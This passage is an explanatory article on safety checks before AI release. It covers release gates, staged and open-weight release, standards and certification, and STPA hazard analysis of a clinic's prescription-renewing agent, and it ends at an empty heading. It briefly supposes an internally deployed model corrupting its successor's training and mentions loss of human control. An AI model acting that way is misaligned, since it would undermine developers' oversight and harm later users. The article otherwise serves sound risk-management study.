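# Safety Protocols Before an AI System Is Released, and the Choice Between Caution and Speed

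## What it means to call an AI system ready for release

An AI system is ready for release when the people responsible for it have studied evidence about its dangers and accepted those that remain, for a stated use and a stated group of users. They face this decision with a chatbot on a clinic's website as well as with a frontier model, a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. Sometimes they decide against release. In September 2026, OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

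Developers, regulators and researchers disagree about how safe an AI system must be before release and who should decide. But they mostly share a vocabulary, which safety engineers developed for ordinary products and machines long before anyone needed it for AI.

### Hazard, harm, risk and safeguard

A clinic might want an AI assistant to book appointments by text message. Suppose a patient writes that he has had chest pain since the morning, and the assistant offers him an appointment nine days later. The assistant's tendency to treat urgent messages as routine is a hazard, meaning a state or behaviour of a system that can lead to harm in some circumstances. The harm is the resulting injury, in this case a heart attack that nobody treats in time. The hazard usually causes no harm, because most patients want a check-up and can wait nine days.

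Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who write safety standards, divides the likelihood into three parts: how much people are exposed to the hazard, whether the dangerous event then happens, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the damage. Suppose the clinic receives 10,000 messages a month, 20 of them describe an emergency, and the assistant treats one in ten of those as routine. That makes two dangerous replies a month. Some of these patients will call an ambulance anyway, so on average fewer than two a month will be harmed, but the harm may be death.

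A safeguard is any measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. ISO/IEC rank design changes first, guards second and warnings last, because guards can fail and users may not follow instructions. The clinic could change the design so that the assistant only displays free slots and a receptionist reads everything else. Or it could keep the free-form conversation and add a filter that forwards patients' alarming messages to a nurse. The weakest option is a warning above the chat window to call an ambulance in an emergency.

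Suppose the clinic picks the filter, and it catches three in four dangerous cases. One dangerous reply still gets through every two months. This is the residual risk, which is what remains after safeguards are in place. The filter may also create a new hazard, because if it flags hundreds of harmless messages, the nurse falls behind and real emergencies wait in her queue.

ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so something safe can still carry some risk. They prefer the term "protective helmet" to "safety helmet" because readers tend to take the word "safety" as a guarantee. They tie the tolerable level of risk to "the current values of society". That level also changes, and a risk that people used to accept needs to be reassessed once a better design becomes affordable.

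In *How to deploy AI safely*, Yonatan Zunger, a deputy chief information security officer at Microsoft, writes that a team deploys safely when it understands as many of the possible failures as it can, has a written plan for each, and is ready to respond to failures nobody foresaw. The plan also has to cover the people around the software, which in a clinic means the receptionist, the nurse and the patient who texts at night. Zunger also suggests imagining a room full of well-intentioned but inexperienced new hires in place of the AI, and few clinics would let a new hire triage chest pain alone.

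All this is easier for a clinic than for the developer of a frontier model, because the clinic can count its messages. Nobody has comparable records for risks such as the loss of human control over a powerful model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists this lack of records among the obstacles to measuring such risks.

### From training to open weights

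Release usually happens in stages. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access, from systems that only the developer can use to systems that anyone can download in full. As access widens, more people bear the risk and the release becomes harder for the developer to reverse.

While a model is still in training, almost nobody uses it, and the developer can stop the run or delete the result. The model can still be dangerous if someone steals it, because deleting the original doesn't remove the stolen copy. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) points out that thieves may get hold of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, before the developer has added important safeguards.

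**Internal deployment.** Next, the developer's own staff and systems use the model, often well before any public release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months. Anthropic began internal use of Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws, on 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April.

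*Internal deployment*, when a company uses a model itself before releasing it, can put outsiders at risk. The model may have access to training infrastructure, security controls and the company's code, and staff sometimes work with versions that lack the usual safety filters. A malicious employee could turn the model against outsiders, and a model that corrupts the training of its successor would affect everyone who later uses that successor. The company can switch an internal model off, but this will not repair training data that the model has already spoiled. Outsiders have little chance to notice any of these problems. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) identifies internal deployment as the stage with no external accountability, whereas public scrutiny often pushes companies to fix the products they sell.

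**Limited access.** The developer then gives selected outsiders access. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small set of cybersecurity partners and, as of April 2026, had no plan to sell it generally, on the grounds that wide availability would speed up attacks on major operating systems and browsers. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can revoke access, but partners can still share passwords or screens. The developer has even less control once the weights leave its servers. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and intended to publish the weights later, but Solaiman records that they leaked after 12 days.

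In a **general release**, anyone can sign up to use the model through a website or through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to it. The risk extends to people who never use the product, such as those who receive a fraudulent email written with it. The developer can still watch for misuse, repair safeguards and withdraw the model, but withdrawal doesn't undo past harm, and it cuts off customers who have built on the service. The UK government also treats giving an existing model new powers, such as internet access, as a separate stage. The clinic's assistant, for example, poses a different risk once it can cancel appointments as well as book them, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

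In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights for anyone to download. Nobody can recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, weighs these drawbacks against gains in privacy, competition, local control and outside auditing. Open-weight release also matters for frontier risks because, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

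The UK government advises taking small or reversible steps before large or irreversible ones, so that a developer can notice harm in time to limit it.

### The parts of a release gate

A release gate is a point that a system may not pass until named people accept stated evidence. A developer can put one before each of the stages above. Many arguments about release as a single decision are about a gate that the developer placed too late, for instance after months of internal use.

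The evidence usually includes evaluations, which are planned tests of what a system can do or tends to do, and red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the system fail or cause harm. It should also include whatever went wrong at the previous stage. The clinic might run its assistant on two thousand old messages with known outcomes, then have the reception staff spend an afternoon trying to make it fail. Some developers also arrange their evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

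The criterion comes next. It is the result that counts as good enough, and it should be specific enough for two people to check and agree on. "The assistant treats at most one emergency message in 200 as routine" meets that standard, while "the assistant handles emergencies well" is too vague. The UK government asks for thresholds that can be checked this way. It adds that no fixed set of tests is likely to detect every risk from frontier models reliably, so the people deciding should also consider unexpected findings. Frontier developers often write the criterion as a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which stronger safeguards become due. Ziosi and colleagues find two common weaknesses in how companies apply such thresholds. Many leave no safety margin for errors in the tests, and companies judge each risk separately without explaining how they would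 judge the total.

Whether a system is declared ready depends partly on who can approve its release and who can block it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for the most severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework remains the foundation of its approach. A veto is a stronger power than advice. In the clinic, for example, the manager might sign while the doctor responsible for patient safety can stop the launch. In aviation, part of the decision is made outside the company, since the US regulator, not the manufacturer, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, as Ziosi and colleagues note.

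A gate needs more verdicts than yes and no:

- **Release.** The evidence meets the criterion for the intended use.
- **Release with limits.** The clinic opens the assistant only to patients who are moving an existing appointment, or Anthropic restricts a model to selected partners.
- **Fix and retest.** The team adds safeguards and then assesses the residual risk afresh, since the repair may have failed or created another hazard.
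- **Cancel.** No available safeguard brings the risk down far enough, or the benefit no longer justifies the work.

OpenAI's advisory group can similarly recommend approving deployment, doing more evaluation, or strengthening protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Signatories of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to setting criteria for acceptable risk and then deciding whether to go on with a model's development and use, as well as its sale. If users find a serious problem after release, the developer may have to recall the system, where the form of release still allows it.

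### The two errors

A release gate can err by letting a harmful system through or by holding back a useful one. A harmful release tends to produce an identifiable victim, but when a useful assistant is held back, the patients who wait in a telephone queue or give up never know that it could have helped them. Withholding a system can also affect people unevenly. Commey argues that it delays only those who cannot get a similar capability elsewhere, so a well-funded attacker may find a substitute while a small company that needs the model for its defence goes without.

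Making a gate stricter usually trades one error for the other, and a little arithmetic shows how sharply. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much a test without a single harmful answer should change anyone's mind. Suppose a harmful model gives a bad answer to one prompt in 100 and an acceptable model to one in 200, and the gate passes only models with a spotless test. On Kaur's figures, a clean result on 138 prompts halves the odds that the model is the harmful one, and a clean result on 458 prompts cuts them to a tenth. The same assumptions give the share of models that would pass:

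| Test, with no failure allowed | Harmful model passes | Acceptable model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 138 prompts | 25% | 50% |
| 458 prompts | 1% | 10% |
| Two rounds of well-aimed red-teaming | 1% | 81% |

Going from 138 prompts to 458 nearly eliminates harmful releases but rejects nine in ten acceptable models. The last row shows that a test that better separates harmful models from acceptable ones can reduce both errors. That row is based on a hypothetical attack that succeeds nine times in ten against a harmful model and one time in ten against an acceptable one, rates that Kaur chose for illustration and did not measure. A much longer test that tolerates a few failures also reduces both errors, but it delays the release of a useful system.

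How strict a given test should be depends on how much damage each kind of error would do. If releasing a harmful system would do 100 times as much damage as holding back a good one, the signers should release only when they put the odds of harm below 1 to 100. If the two errors would do equal damage, they should release when they think harm is less likely than not. People who agree on every test result can therefore still disagree about the release because they weigh the errors differently.

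### Five views on when to release

Some people hold that the developer must show a system to be safe before anyone uses it, and that missing evidence counts against release. Others want developers to set limits in advance and proceed as long as the system stays within those limits or has the safeguards they require. Advocates of staged release would start with a few users and widen access as evidence comes in, because they expect real use to reveal what tests miss. Others think delay often does more harm than release, both to people who go without a useful system and to those who could have used it for protection. Some care less about the standard than about who applies it, and think a developer with money at stake should not decide alone.

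These views can be combined. A company could set its limits before training, release in stages, require a safety case at each stage and give an outside body the veto. Someone who worries mainly about delay could accept all of these measures for open weights, which nobody can take back once they are released, and still want the clinic's assistant in use by next month.

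## What professional and standards bodies ask for before release

A team deciding whether its system is ready for release can consult dozens of published codes, standards and guides. Professional societies write codes of conduct for their members, standards bodies write technical documents for companies, and institutes and government agencies publish advice for anyone. Few of these documents give anyone the power to stop a release, largely because of who writes them and what happens to someone who ignores them.

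### Who writes the documents and how much force they have

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computing professionals, drafted its current code of ethics in public. According to Communications of the ACM, a volunteer task force published drafts, invited comments and surveyed the members until February 2018. ACM's council adopted the code that June.

Countries negotiate international standards through ISO and IEC, whose members are national bodies such as BSI in Britain and DIN in Germany. These bodies send experts to technical committees, and many of the experts work for companies with products in the field. A committee first circulates a draft among its members. Once they reach consensus, which ISO defines as no sustained opposition on any important point, the national bodies vote. A draft International Standard needs approval from at least 75% of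 those voting (ISO, 2026).

This procedure makes it hard for one company or country to write a rule that suits only itself. It probably also explains why the resulting standards contain so few numbers. A limit such as one missed emergency in 200 might suit a clinic, but a committee would have to find limits that hospitals, carmakers and banks in dozens of countries could all accept.

The documents differ a good deal in how binding they are. A code of ethics binds the members of the society that adopted it, and the harshest penalty the society can impose is usually expulsion. Guidance is not binding, but a court or an insurer may later ask why a company ignored it. A certifiable standard consists of requirements that an auditor can check one by one. Companies adopt such standards voluntarily, or because a large customer won't sign a contract without the certificate.

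A standard gains legal effect when a law refers to it. In the European Union, the Commission can ask the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for a "harmonised" standard. Once the Commission cites that standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a company following it meets the parts of the law it covers. By contrast, *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) points out that a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI work, does not automatically mean that a company complies with the EU's AI Act.

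### What a professional owes the public

Principle 2.5 is the closest ACM's code comes to a rule about release. ACM (2018) writes that computing professionals should take "extraordinary care" to find and reduce risks in machine learning systems. If they can't reliably predict a system's future risks, they must reassess those risks frequently while people use the system, "or it should not be deployed".

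As a whole, the principle is more permissive than its last words suggest. A team may release a system whose risks it cannot predict, as long as it keeps checking the system. The clinic from the previous section could comply by having a nurse review a sample of the assistant's conversations every month, but it would breach the principle if it launched the assistant and moved the whole team to another project. The principle is hardest to satisfy for open weights, because a developer sees little of what people do with their copies and can't act on what it learns. ACM doesn't draw that conclusion, but it seems to follow from the wording.

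ACM also says that where misuse or harm is predictable or unavoidable, "the best option may be to not implement the system". It says professionals must report signs of risk and may have to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing. It adds that they should examine the situation carefully before reporting, since a misguided report can also do harm.

ACM's booklet illustrates how to apply its guidance with an invented case. Quinn, a medical researcher, has built a tool that links anonymised genetic results, diagnoses and social media posts. She has found a bug in it, suspects there are others, and wants to publish the source code so that outsiders can find them. ACM warns that publishing the code could help someone re-identify the patients, even if the data stay private. Although Quinn wants to publish for safety reasons, ACM advises the team to consult its ethics board before releasing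 anything, and to consider at first giving the code only to people who ask for it and accept restrictions.

Under the *Code of Ethics* that the IEEE Computer Society and ACM wrote jointly for software engineers, engineers should approve software only if they have "a well-founded belief that it is safe". This puts the burden of proof on the engineer, who needs positive grounds for that belief and can't rely on not knowing of any danger. An engineer who approves software because the deadline has arrived breaches the code.

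Under the general code of IEEE, the international engineering society, members promise to hold public safety "paramount", to disclose dangers promptly and not to retaliate against people who report violations. The code has no rule about release, but the promise not to retaliate matters for pre-release checks because the person who finds a fault is often junior to the person who wants to launch.

All of these duties fall on individuals, who may have little power over the decision. An ACM member who sees a breach "should consider" reporting it to ACM, which can then act against a member but not against the employer. Software engineers rarely need a licence to work, so expulsion damages their careers far less than it would damage a doctor's. Other professions are revising their codes with AI in mind. The Institution of Civil Engineers, for example, overhauled its code in April 2026 and gave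 the rise of AI as one reason, according to ICE (2026).

In a later policy statement, ACM (2022) called on developers to carry out "extensive impact assessments" before they deploy AI systems. A team that needs a method for these assessments has to turn to the standards bodies.

### Standards for managing risk

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for AI management systems, the policies, roles and records an organisation uses to control its work on AI. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) traces its structure to ISO's older standards for quality and information security. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, and a company that supplies the clinic's assistant would work through them roughly in order. The company decides which activities the system covers and whose interests they affect, and its top managers adopt a policy and assign responsibilities. It assesses the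 risks, and also the impact on individuals and society where that could be serious. It then provides trained staff and resources, runs its projects according to plan, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds.

An annex adds 38 controls. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for applications built on language models, groups them under policy, roles, impact assessment, life cycle, data, transparency and relations with third parties. The company may leave a control out if it records why.

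Under one life-cycle control, the company must write a deployment plan and make sure the system meets the appropriate requirements before it goes live. Another control requires the company to document how it will test the system and by what criteria. But the company chooses both the requirements and the criteria.

A company that wants a certificate hires an accredited outside body to audit it. The certificate typically lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year in between.

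Two companion documents go into more detail, but organisations cannot be certified against them. ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO's general guidance on risk management to AI. It describes a cycle in which a team identifies risks, analyses them, decides which it can accept, treats the rest and keeps monitoring. ISO/IEC 42005 describes how to assess the impact of a single system. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) contrasts it with ISO/IEC 42001, which covers all of an organisation's AI activities. For the clinic, this assessment would consider patients who write poor English or text at three in the morning, and record what happens to them if the assistant misreads a message.

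"Risk" means something different in these documents than it does in safety engineering. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) gives both the safety engineers' definition and one from general management, which defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" and allows that effect to be positive. A late launch is a risk in the management sense, and a company can list it in the same risk register as a missed heart attack.

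The AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in January 2023, is voluntary and offers no certification. It has four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. Under "manage", an organisation determines whether the system achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should go ahead. The organisation should safely stop developing and deploying a system that presents unacceptable risk, for instance because severe harm is already occurring or a catastrophe is possible, until it can manage the risk sufficiently. However, NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk it tolerates, so two companies could follow the framework, get the same test results and reach opposite decisions.

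### Standards for engineering safe systems

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly, such as the circuit that stops a factory press when a hand comes near. Engineers have long used standards such as IEC 61508 to specify what such a circuit must do, build it, and test it against the specification.

Machine learning fits this sequence badly. Nobody fully specifies what a trained model should do with every possible input, and no test can cover them all. ISO/IEC warn in the 2024 report that a model is incorrect if its training data lack an important case. A model that keeps learning after release moves away from the behaviour that the engineers tested.

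The report, known as TR 5469, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard equipment run by AI, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. It classifies AI technology by how far engineers can show that it complies with existing safety standards, and combines these classes with levels of use based on how directly the AI affects safety. A simple model whose workings engineers understand may fit the existing standards. Deep neural networks usually do not, and for those the report describes further properties to examine and techniques to try. It is a technical report and contains no requirements, so a team cannot pass or fail it. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a critique of the report, system safety specialist Ladkin (2024) calls it an open question how engineers may verify learned components in safety-critical applications at all.

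The TS 22440 series is meant to turn the report's descriptions into requirements, with separate parts for guidance and worked examples. According to BSI, existing safety standards do not comprehensively address AI, which discourages industries from using it. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes the series as joint work by experts on AI and experts on functional safety. ISO and IEC approved the project in September 2023 and planned to publish in 2026. Frontier developers have released many generations of models since the approval. The part with examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, was still a committee draft when national bodies finished commenting on it on 11 April 2026.

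*ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (Kindermann, 2025) is a message to a mailing list for safety engineers from the head of functional safety at a German maker of industrial sensors. Kindermann expects that an engineer who used AI in a safety function today would have to explain after an accident why he took the risk, though he thinks engineers may some day have to explain why they did not use it. He also complains of people who feed data into a system and "cheer if it showed nice behaviour", and would like them to learn some configuration management first.

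Carmakers have gone further than most. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800) contains requirements for managing AI safety and a reference life cycle for AI components. Engineers use it alongside ISO 26262, the established standard for electronic systems in cars. Under ISO 26262, someone must sign the release of a system for production, and the record must include their name, the date and the exact version. Few of the other documents come as close to the release gate described in the previous section. ISO is now building a fuller series. In October 2026 it registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, which will set general requirements for every kind of AI in production vehicles.

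UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires the developer to write a safety case that covers a long list of topics. An independent assessor checks whether the safety case covers them. UL doesn't prescribe a number of test miles or a maximum accident rate, so the developer must justify its own figures.

Two IEEE standards concern design. Under IEEE 7000, a team asks the people a system will affect what they value, turns the answers into requirements and keeps a record linking each requirement to its origin. IEEE 7009 covers fail-safe design, in which a system falls back to a safe state when something goes wrong. For example, a delivery robot that loses its camera should stop, preferably out of traffic.

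These engineering standards have limited scope. In TR 5469, harm means physical injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. ACM also counts the unjustified disclosure of information and damage to reputation as harm. Functional safety also presupposes equipment with a defined task, and a general-purpose model has no defined task until someone builds a product on it.

### Advice from engineers and from the AI industry

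The Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body, wrote *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) for people who can't wait for the standards to be finished. The working group included staff from defence firms and air traffic control, and former inspectors of nuclear and workplace safety. The guidance lists ten subjects that a team should cover before it relies on AI, including data, security, human factors and maintenance.

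They recommend surrounding the AI with fixed rules that keep it from acting outside safe limits. In the clinic, such a rule could send every message containing the words "chest pain" to a nurse, regardless of the model's output. When an AI assistant does work that would require a person to pass a competence test, they suggest giving the assistant a similar test and repeating it at regular intervals.

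The IET recommends precaution where the consequences can be severe and uncertainty remains. It accepts that the benefits may well outweigh an occasional error when a machine works behind a guard and a wrong decision hurts nobody. In 2024 it found "no generally agreed body of knowledge" on what would be enough to assure the safety of AI, and it warned readers that following its guidance might not satisfy the law.

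The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, universities and civil society groups, published its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* for developers of general-purpose models in 2023. A developer selects its model's capability and planned release method, and receives a matching list of recommended practices. The list is shorter for a narrow model behind an API than for a frontier model. The Partnership advises developers of frontier models to start with staged releases and restricted access, and to consider open weights only after they are confident in their handling of the risks.

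### Who can stop a release

The table puts one question to all these documents: does the text contain a rule that stops a release, and who applies it?

| Document | Rule that stops a release | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|
| ACM code | Do not deploy a system with unpredictable risks unless someone keeps reassessing them | Each professional |
| Software engineering code | Approve only with well-founded belief in safety | The engineer who approves |
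| IEEE code | None, but a duty to disclose dangers | Each member |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company's own release requirements | The company, with an auditor checking the process |
| ISO/IEC 23894 and 42005 | None | Nobody |
| NIST framework | Cease while risk is unacceptable | The company, by its own tolerance |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | None; requirements to follow in TS 22440 | Nobody |
| ISO/PAS 8800 with ISO 26262 | No production release without sufficient evidence of safety | A named person at the manufacturer |
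| UL 4600 | No claim to conform without an adequate safety case | The developer and an independent assessor |
| IEEE 7000 and 7009 | No general rule | The design team |
| IET guidance | None, but advice to take precautions | The engineering team |
| Partnership on AI guidance | None, but advice to restrict frontier models at first | The developer |

Where a stop rule exists, the person who applies it nearly always works for the developer. Outsiders assess companies under ISO/IEC 42001 and UL 4600, but they judge only whether the company may claim to follow the standard. A company that fails loses that claim but can still launch, unless a law or a customer requires the claim. The professional codes do contain stop rules, but these depend on individuals whom a manager can overrule or take off the project.

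### What a certificate covers

Buyers are most likely to encounter ISO/IEC 42001 among these documents, because suppliers can show them the certificate. The certificate means that an auditor examined how the company manages its AI work, not that anyone outside the company tested the product.

Suppose the supplier of the clinic's assistant decides that missing one emergency in ten is acceptable. It writes down its reasons, a director signs them, and a committee reviews the figure every quarter. The auditor may ask hard questions about how the company chose that figure, but can't fail it for the figure itself because the standard sets no limit. With 20 emergencies a month, the certified assistant gives two dangerous replies a month, while an uncertified rival might miss only one emergency in 200, or one every ten months.

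The gap has several causes. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* points out that the standard leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contract or law. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposed method for scoring AI risks, adds that the standard lacks a technical list of the ways AI fails. The company also chooses which of its activities the certificate covers, so a buyer has to check whether the product is included. Finally, the auditors come once a year, and a supplier may replace the model underneath its product several times between visits.

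A 2023 accident in San Francisco shows the limits of this kind of audit. A robotaxi operated by Cruise hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, stopped, then tried to pull over to the kerb and dragged her about six metres. An auditor of management systems could have asked whether Cruise assessed risks, assigned responsibility and learned from incidents, but it would take engineers with access to the car to determine whether it could detect a person underneath it. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) uses the Cruise case to try out a remedy in which assessors add a separate diagnosis of the system itself to each line of a 42001 audit. They leave the audit's verdict unchanged so that nobody mistakes one finding for the other.

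Another proposal, from *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026), is to issue two certificates, one for the management system and one for the product. Some tools for assessing products already exist. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* describes a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer that assessors can use to examine a single system step by step, covering its reliability, fairness and security, among other things. But a product certificate needs an agreed description of the product. For the clinic's assistant, the product might be the model, the instructions given to it, the filter, the link to the appointment book, or all of these in a particular version. Standards bodies have only begun to settle this. In April 2026, ISO (2026) listed a proposal for a framework that would describe AI systems as objects of conformity assessment.

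Defenders of process standards can answer that the standards are meant to make responsibility traceable, not to test products. If a patient dies after the assistant offers an appointment nine days away, a company with a working management system can find out who accepted the figure of one in ten, on what evidence, and who was supposed to review it. People may also check more carefully before they sign if they know their name will be on the record. And a process carries over to the next version of the model, whereas a test result applies only to the version tested.

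*TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how TVS SCS UK, a supply chain company, applied ISO/IEC 42001 to an AI assistant it built for its staff. The company first mapped the standard's requirements onto its existing management systems, including the one for information security. It then set out who was responsible for which risks and how to reassess their likelihood and impact periodically, and it planned regular interviews with users. These steps give users a way to raise complaints, but they don't prove that the assistant gives good answers.

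There is little evidence so far that certification makes products safer. *LAAF* notes that accredited certification began only in 2024 and 2025, so few certified companies have much of a record to study. *CORTEX* cites research in which adopting the standard improved how organisations govern their AI. This gives the defenders some support, but better governance does not necessarily mean fewer injuries. Traceability also helps mainly those who can see the records, and patients and journalists usually can't. A clinic that is about to buy has more leverage, and can ask a certified supplier what rate of missed emergencies it accepted and who signed off on that rate.

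## The view that safety must be shown first: hazard analysis and safety cases

Safety engineers would ask the clinic's supplier for more than a certificate. In industries such as nuclear power and aviation, they expect anyone who exposes others to a risk to show beforehand that the risk is acceptable.

Supporters of this view put the burden of proof on the developer because it earns money from the release and can inspect the design, run tests and change the product. Patients can do none of these things, and often don't know they are taking a risk. If objectors had to prove danger, they would need to find faults in a system they can't examine. A developer could then help its own case by not looking hard for faults, since a report of no known failures doesn't show how much testing the developer did.

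Engineers have also learned from accidents in which every part worked as designed. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that was supposed to cut its engines on touchdown. When its legs unfolded during the descent, their sensors sent a false landing signal, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground. The engineers knew that the legs could produce such signals, but nobody had put this into the software's requirements, so each part could have passed its own tests.

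*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) similarly argues that engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they took throughout its design to make a crash unlikely, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. British nuclear operators began writing formal safety cases on this principle in 1965, and offshore oil and gas operators have had to produce them under regulations from 1992.

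### Finding the hazards

Suppose the clinic now wants an AI agent that renews prescriptions. A patient texts to ask for more of a drug she already takes. The agent asks her questions, looks up her records, then renews the prescription, refuses, or passes the request to a doctor.

The company Doctronic already runs such an agent in a Utah pilot covering about 190 drugs. State and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah officials waived the requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it won't intervene.

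A safety engineer might begin with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst asks who or what can act on a process, what information they use, and how that could go wrong.

The first step is to list the losses, meaning anything that the people affected are unwilling to lose. For the clinic, these are a patient's death or injury and the exposure of medical records. Next come the hazards, which the analyst describes as states of the whole system:

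- **H-1:** A patient has a valid prescription for a drug that her current condition rules out.
- **H-2:** A patient runs out of a drug she still needs.
- **H-3:** Someone with no right to a patient's records can read them.

Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to limit this list to no more than about ten hazards and to leave out causes. "The model misreads a dose" doesn't belong on it because it is only one of many possible causes of H-1, and a team that starts from causes may overlook the less obvious ones. The analyst then inverts each hazard to get a safety constraint. For H-1, the constraint is that the clinic must not leave a patient with a valid prescription for a drug her condition rules out. A second constraint is that if this happens anyway, the clinic must find out and reach her before she comes to harm.

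The team then draws a control structure, a diagram that places whoever gives instructions above whoever receives them. In this clinic, the medical director sets rules for the doctors, the doctors can overrule the agent, the agent sends renewals to the pharmacy, and the pharmacy supplies the patient. Downward arrows show instructions and upward arrows show feedback. Sometimes the team can spot a flaw from the diagram alone, such as an agent that can renew a drug but receives no feedback about changes that make the drug dangerous.

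The Utah pilot has a gap of this kind. The agent can consult a dispensing record, which shows what pharmacies have handed out. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists information that may be in a full medical record but missing from a dispensing record: laboratory results, blood pressure readings, allergies, a new diagnosis, a pregnancy, or a hospital's decision to stop a drug whose prescription still looks active.

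Once the diagram is finished, the team asks when each instruction would be unsafe. There are four kinds of unsafe control action, and Leveson and Thomas maintain that the list is provably complete. The examples below concern apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause dangerous bleeding.

| Kind of unsafe action | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not acting when action is needed | The agent doesn't renew apixaban for a patient who still needs it and has two days' tablets left | H-2 |
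| Acting when it is dangerous | The agent renews apixaban after a hospital has stopped it | H-1 |
| Acting too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent sends the renewal before the patient has answered questions about bleeding | H-1 |
| Stopping too soon or continuing too long | The agent keeps a repeat authorisation open for a year while the patient's kidneys are failing | H-1 |

Each example includes the circumstances, because renewing apixaban is usually right. The last kind applies only to actions with a duration, so it fits a repeat authorisation but not a single renewal. Analysts are supposed to list an unsafe action even where a safeguard exists. All four rows therefore stay in the table even if a doctor reviews every renewal, because the doctor may be ill, hurried or wrong.

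The next step is to work backwards from each row to what could cause it, for example what could lead the agent to renew a drug that a hospital has stopped. Every controller acts on an internal picture of the situation, which STPA calls a process model, and this picture can be wrong. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a lander whose computer registers a landing while the craft is still in the air. The agent's data might likewise show a prescription as active after the hospital has cancelled it. This could happen because the hospital doesn't share records with the clinic, or because its letter arrives as a scan that the agent can't read. The patient might also think the agent is asking about her address when it asks whether anything has changed.

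Other scenarios begin with a correct decision. For example, the agent refuses the renewal, but the pharmacy has already set up an automatic refill and posts the tablets anyway.

Each scenario gives the team a more specific constraint and something to test. Before renewing apixaban, the agent must ask about bleeding, other medicines and planned operations, and must pass any worrying answer to a doctor. To test this, the clinic could invent 300 patients whose hospital letters contradict their dispensing records, deliver some of the letters late, and count how many requests reach a doctor.

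In May 2026, the Utah office proposed very similar rules for apixaban, plus a first supply of only 30 days and a visit to a physician at around day 90. It also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. Clinical experts had reviewed the list before launch and removed several other drugs, but members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised these concerns once the pilot was running. Physicians were still reviewing every renewal at that point, which limited the danger. Even so, a safety engineer would have wanted the questions about bleeding settled before the first patient used the agent.

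### How STPA compares with older methods

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts instead with the system's components. The team lists them, asks how each could fail, and traces the effects. In the clinic, the team would consider a server that goes down, a database that returns the wrong patient's record, or a model that misreads a dose. This is useful, but it can miss harm that occurs when no component fails. The patient can receive a drug that her hospital has stopped even if the dispensing record is accurate, the agent follows its instructions, and the pharmacy supplies what the agent ordered.

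Analysts often combine the failure rates of components into a figure for the whole system. This figure can mislead when its assumptions are wrong. Leveson and Thomas mention an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two of these batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

They also report that in comparisons, STPA found every scenario the older methods found, plus many others, in less time. Leveson developed STPA, so this assessment isn't neutral. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes the method's cost as the main limit on its use, and proposes handing some of the work to language models. When the researchers applied STPA to their own tool, they found new hazards, such as a report being emailed with unresolved errors.

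### Turning the analysis into a safety case

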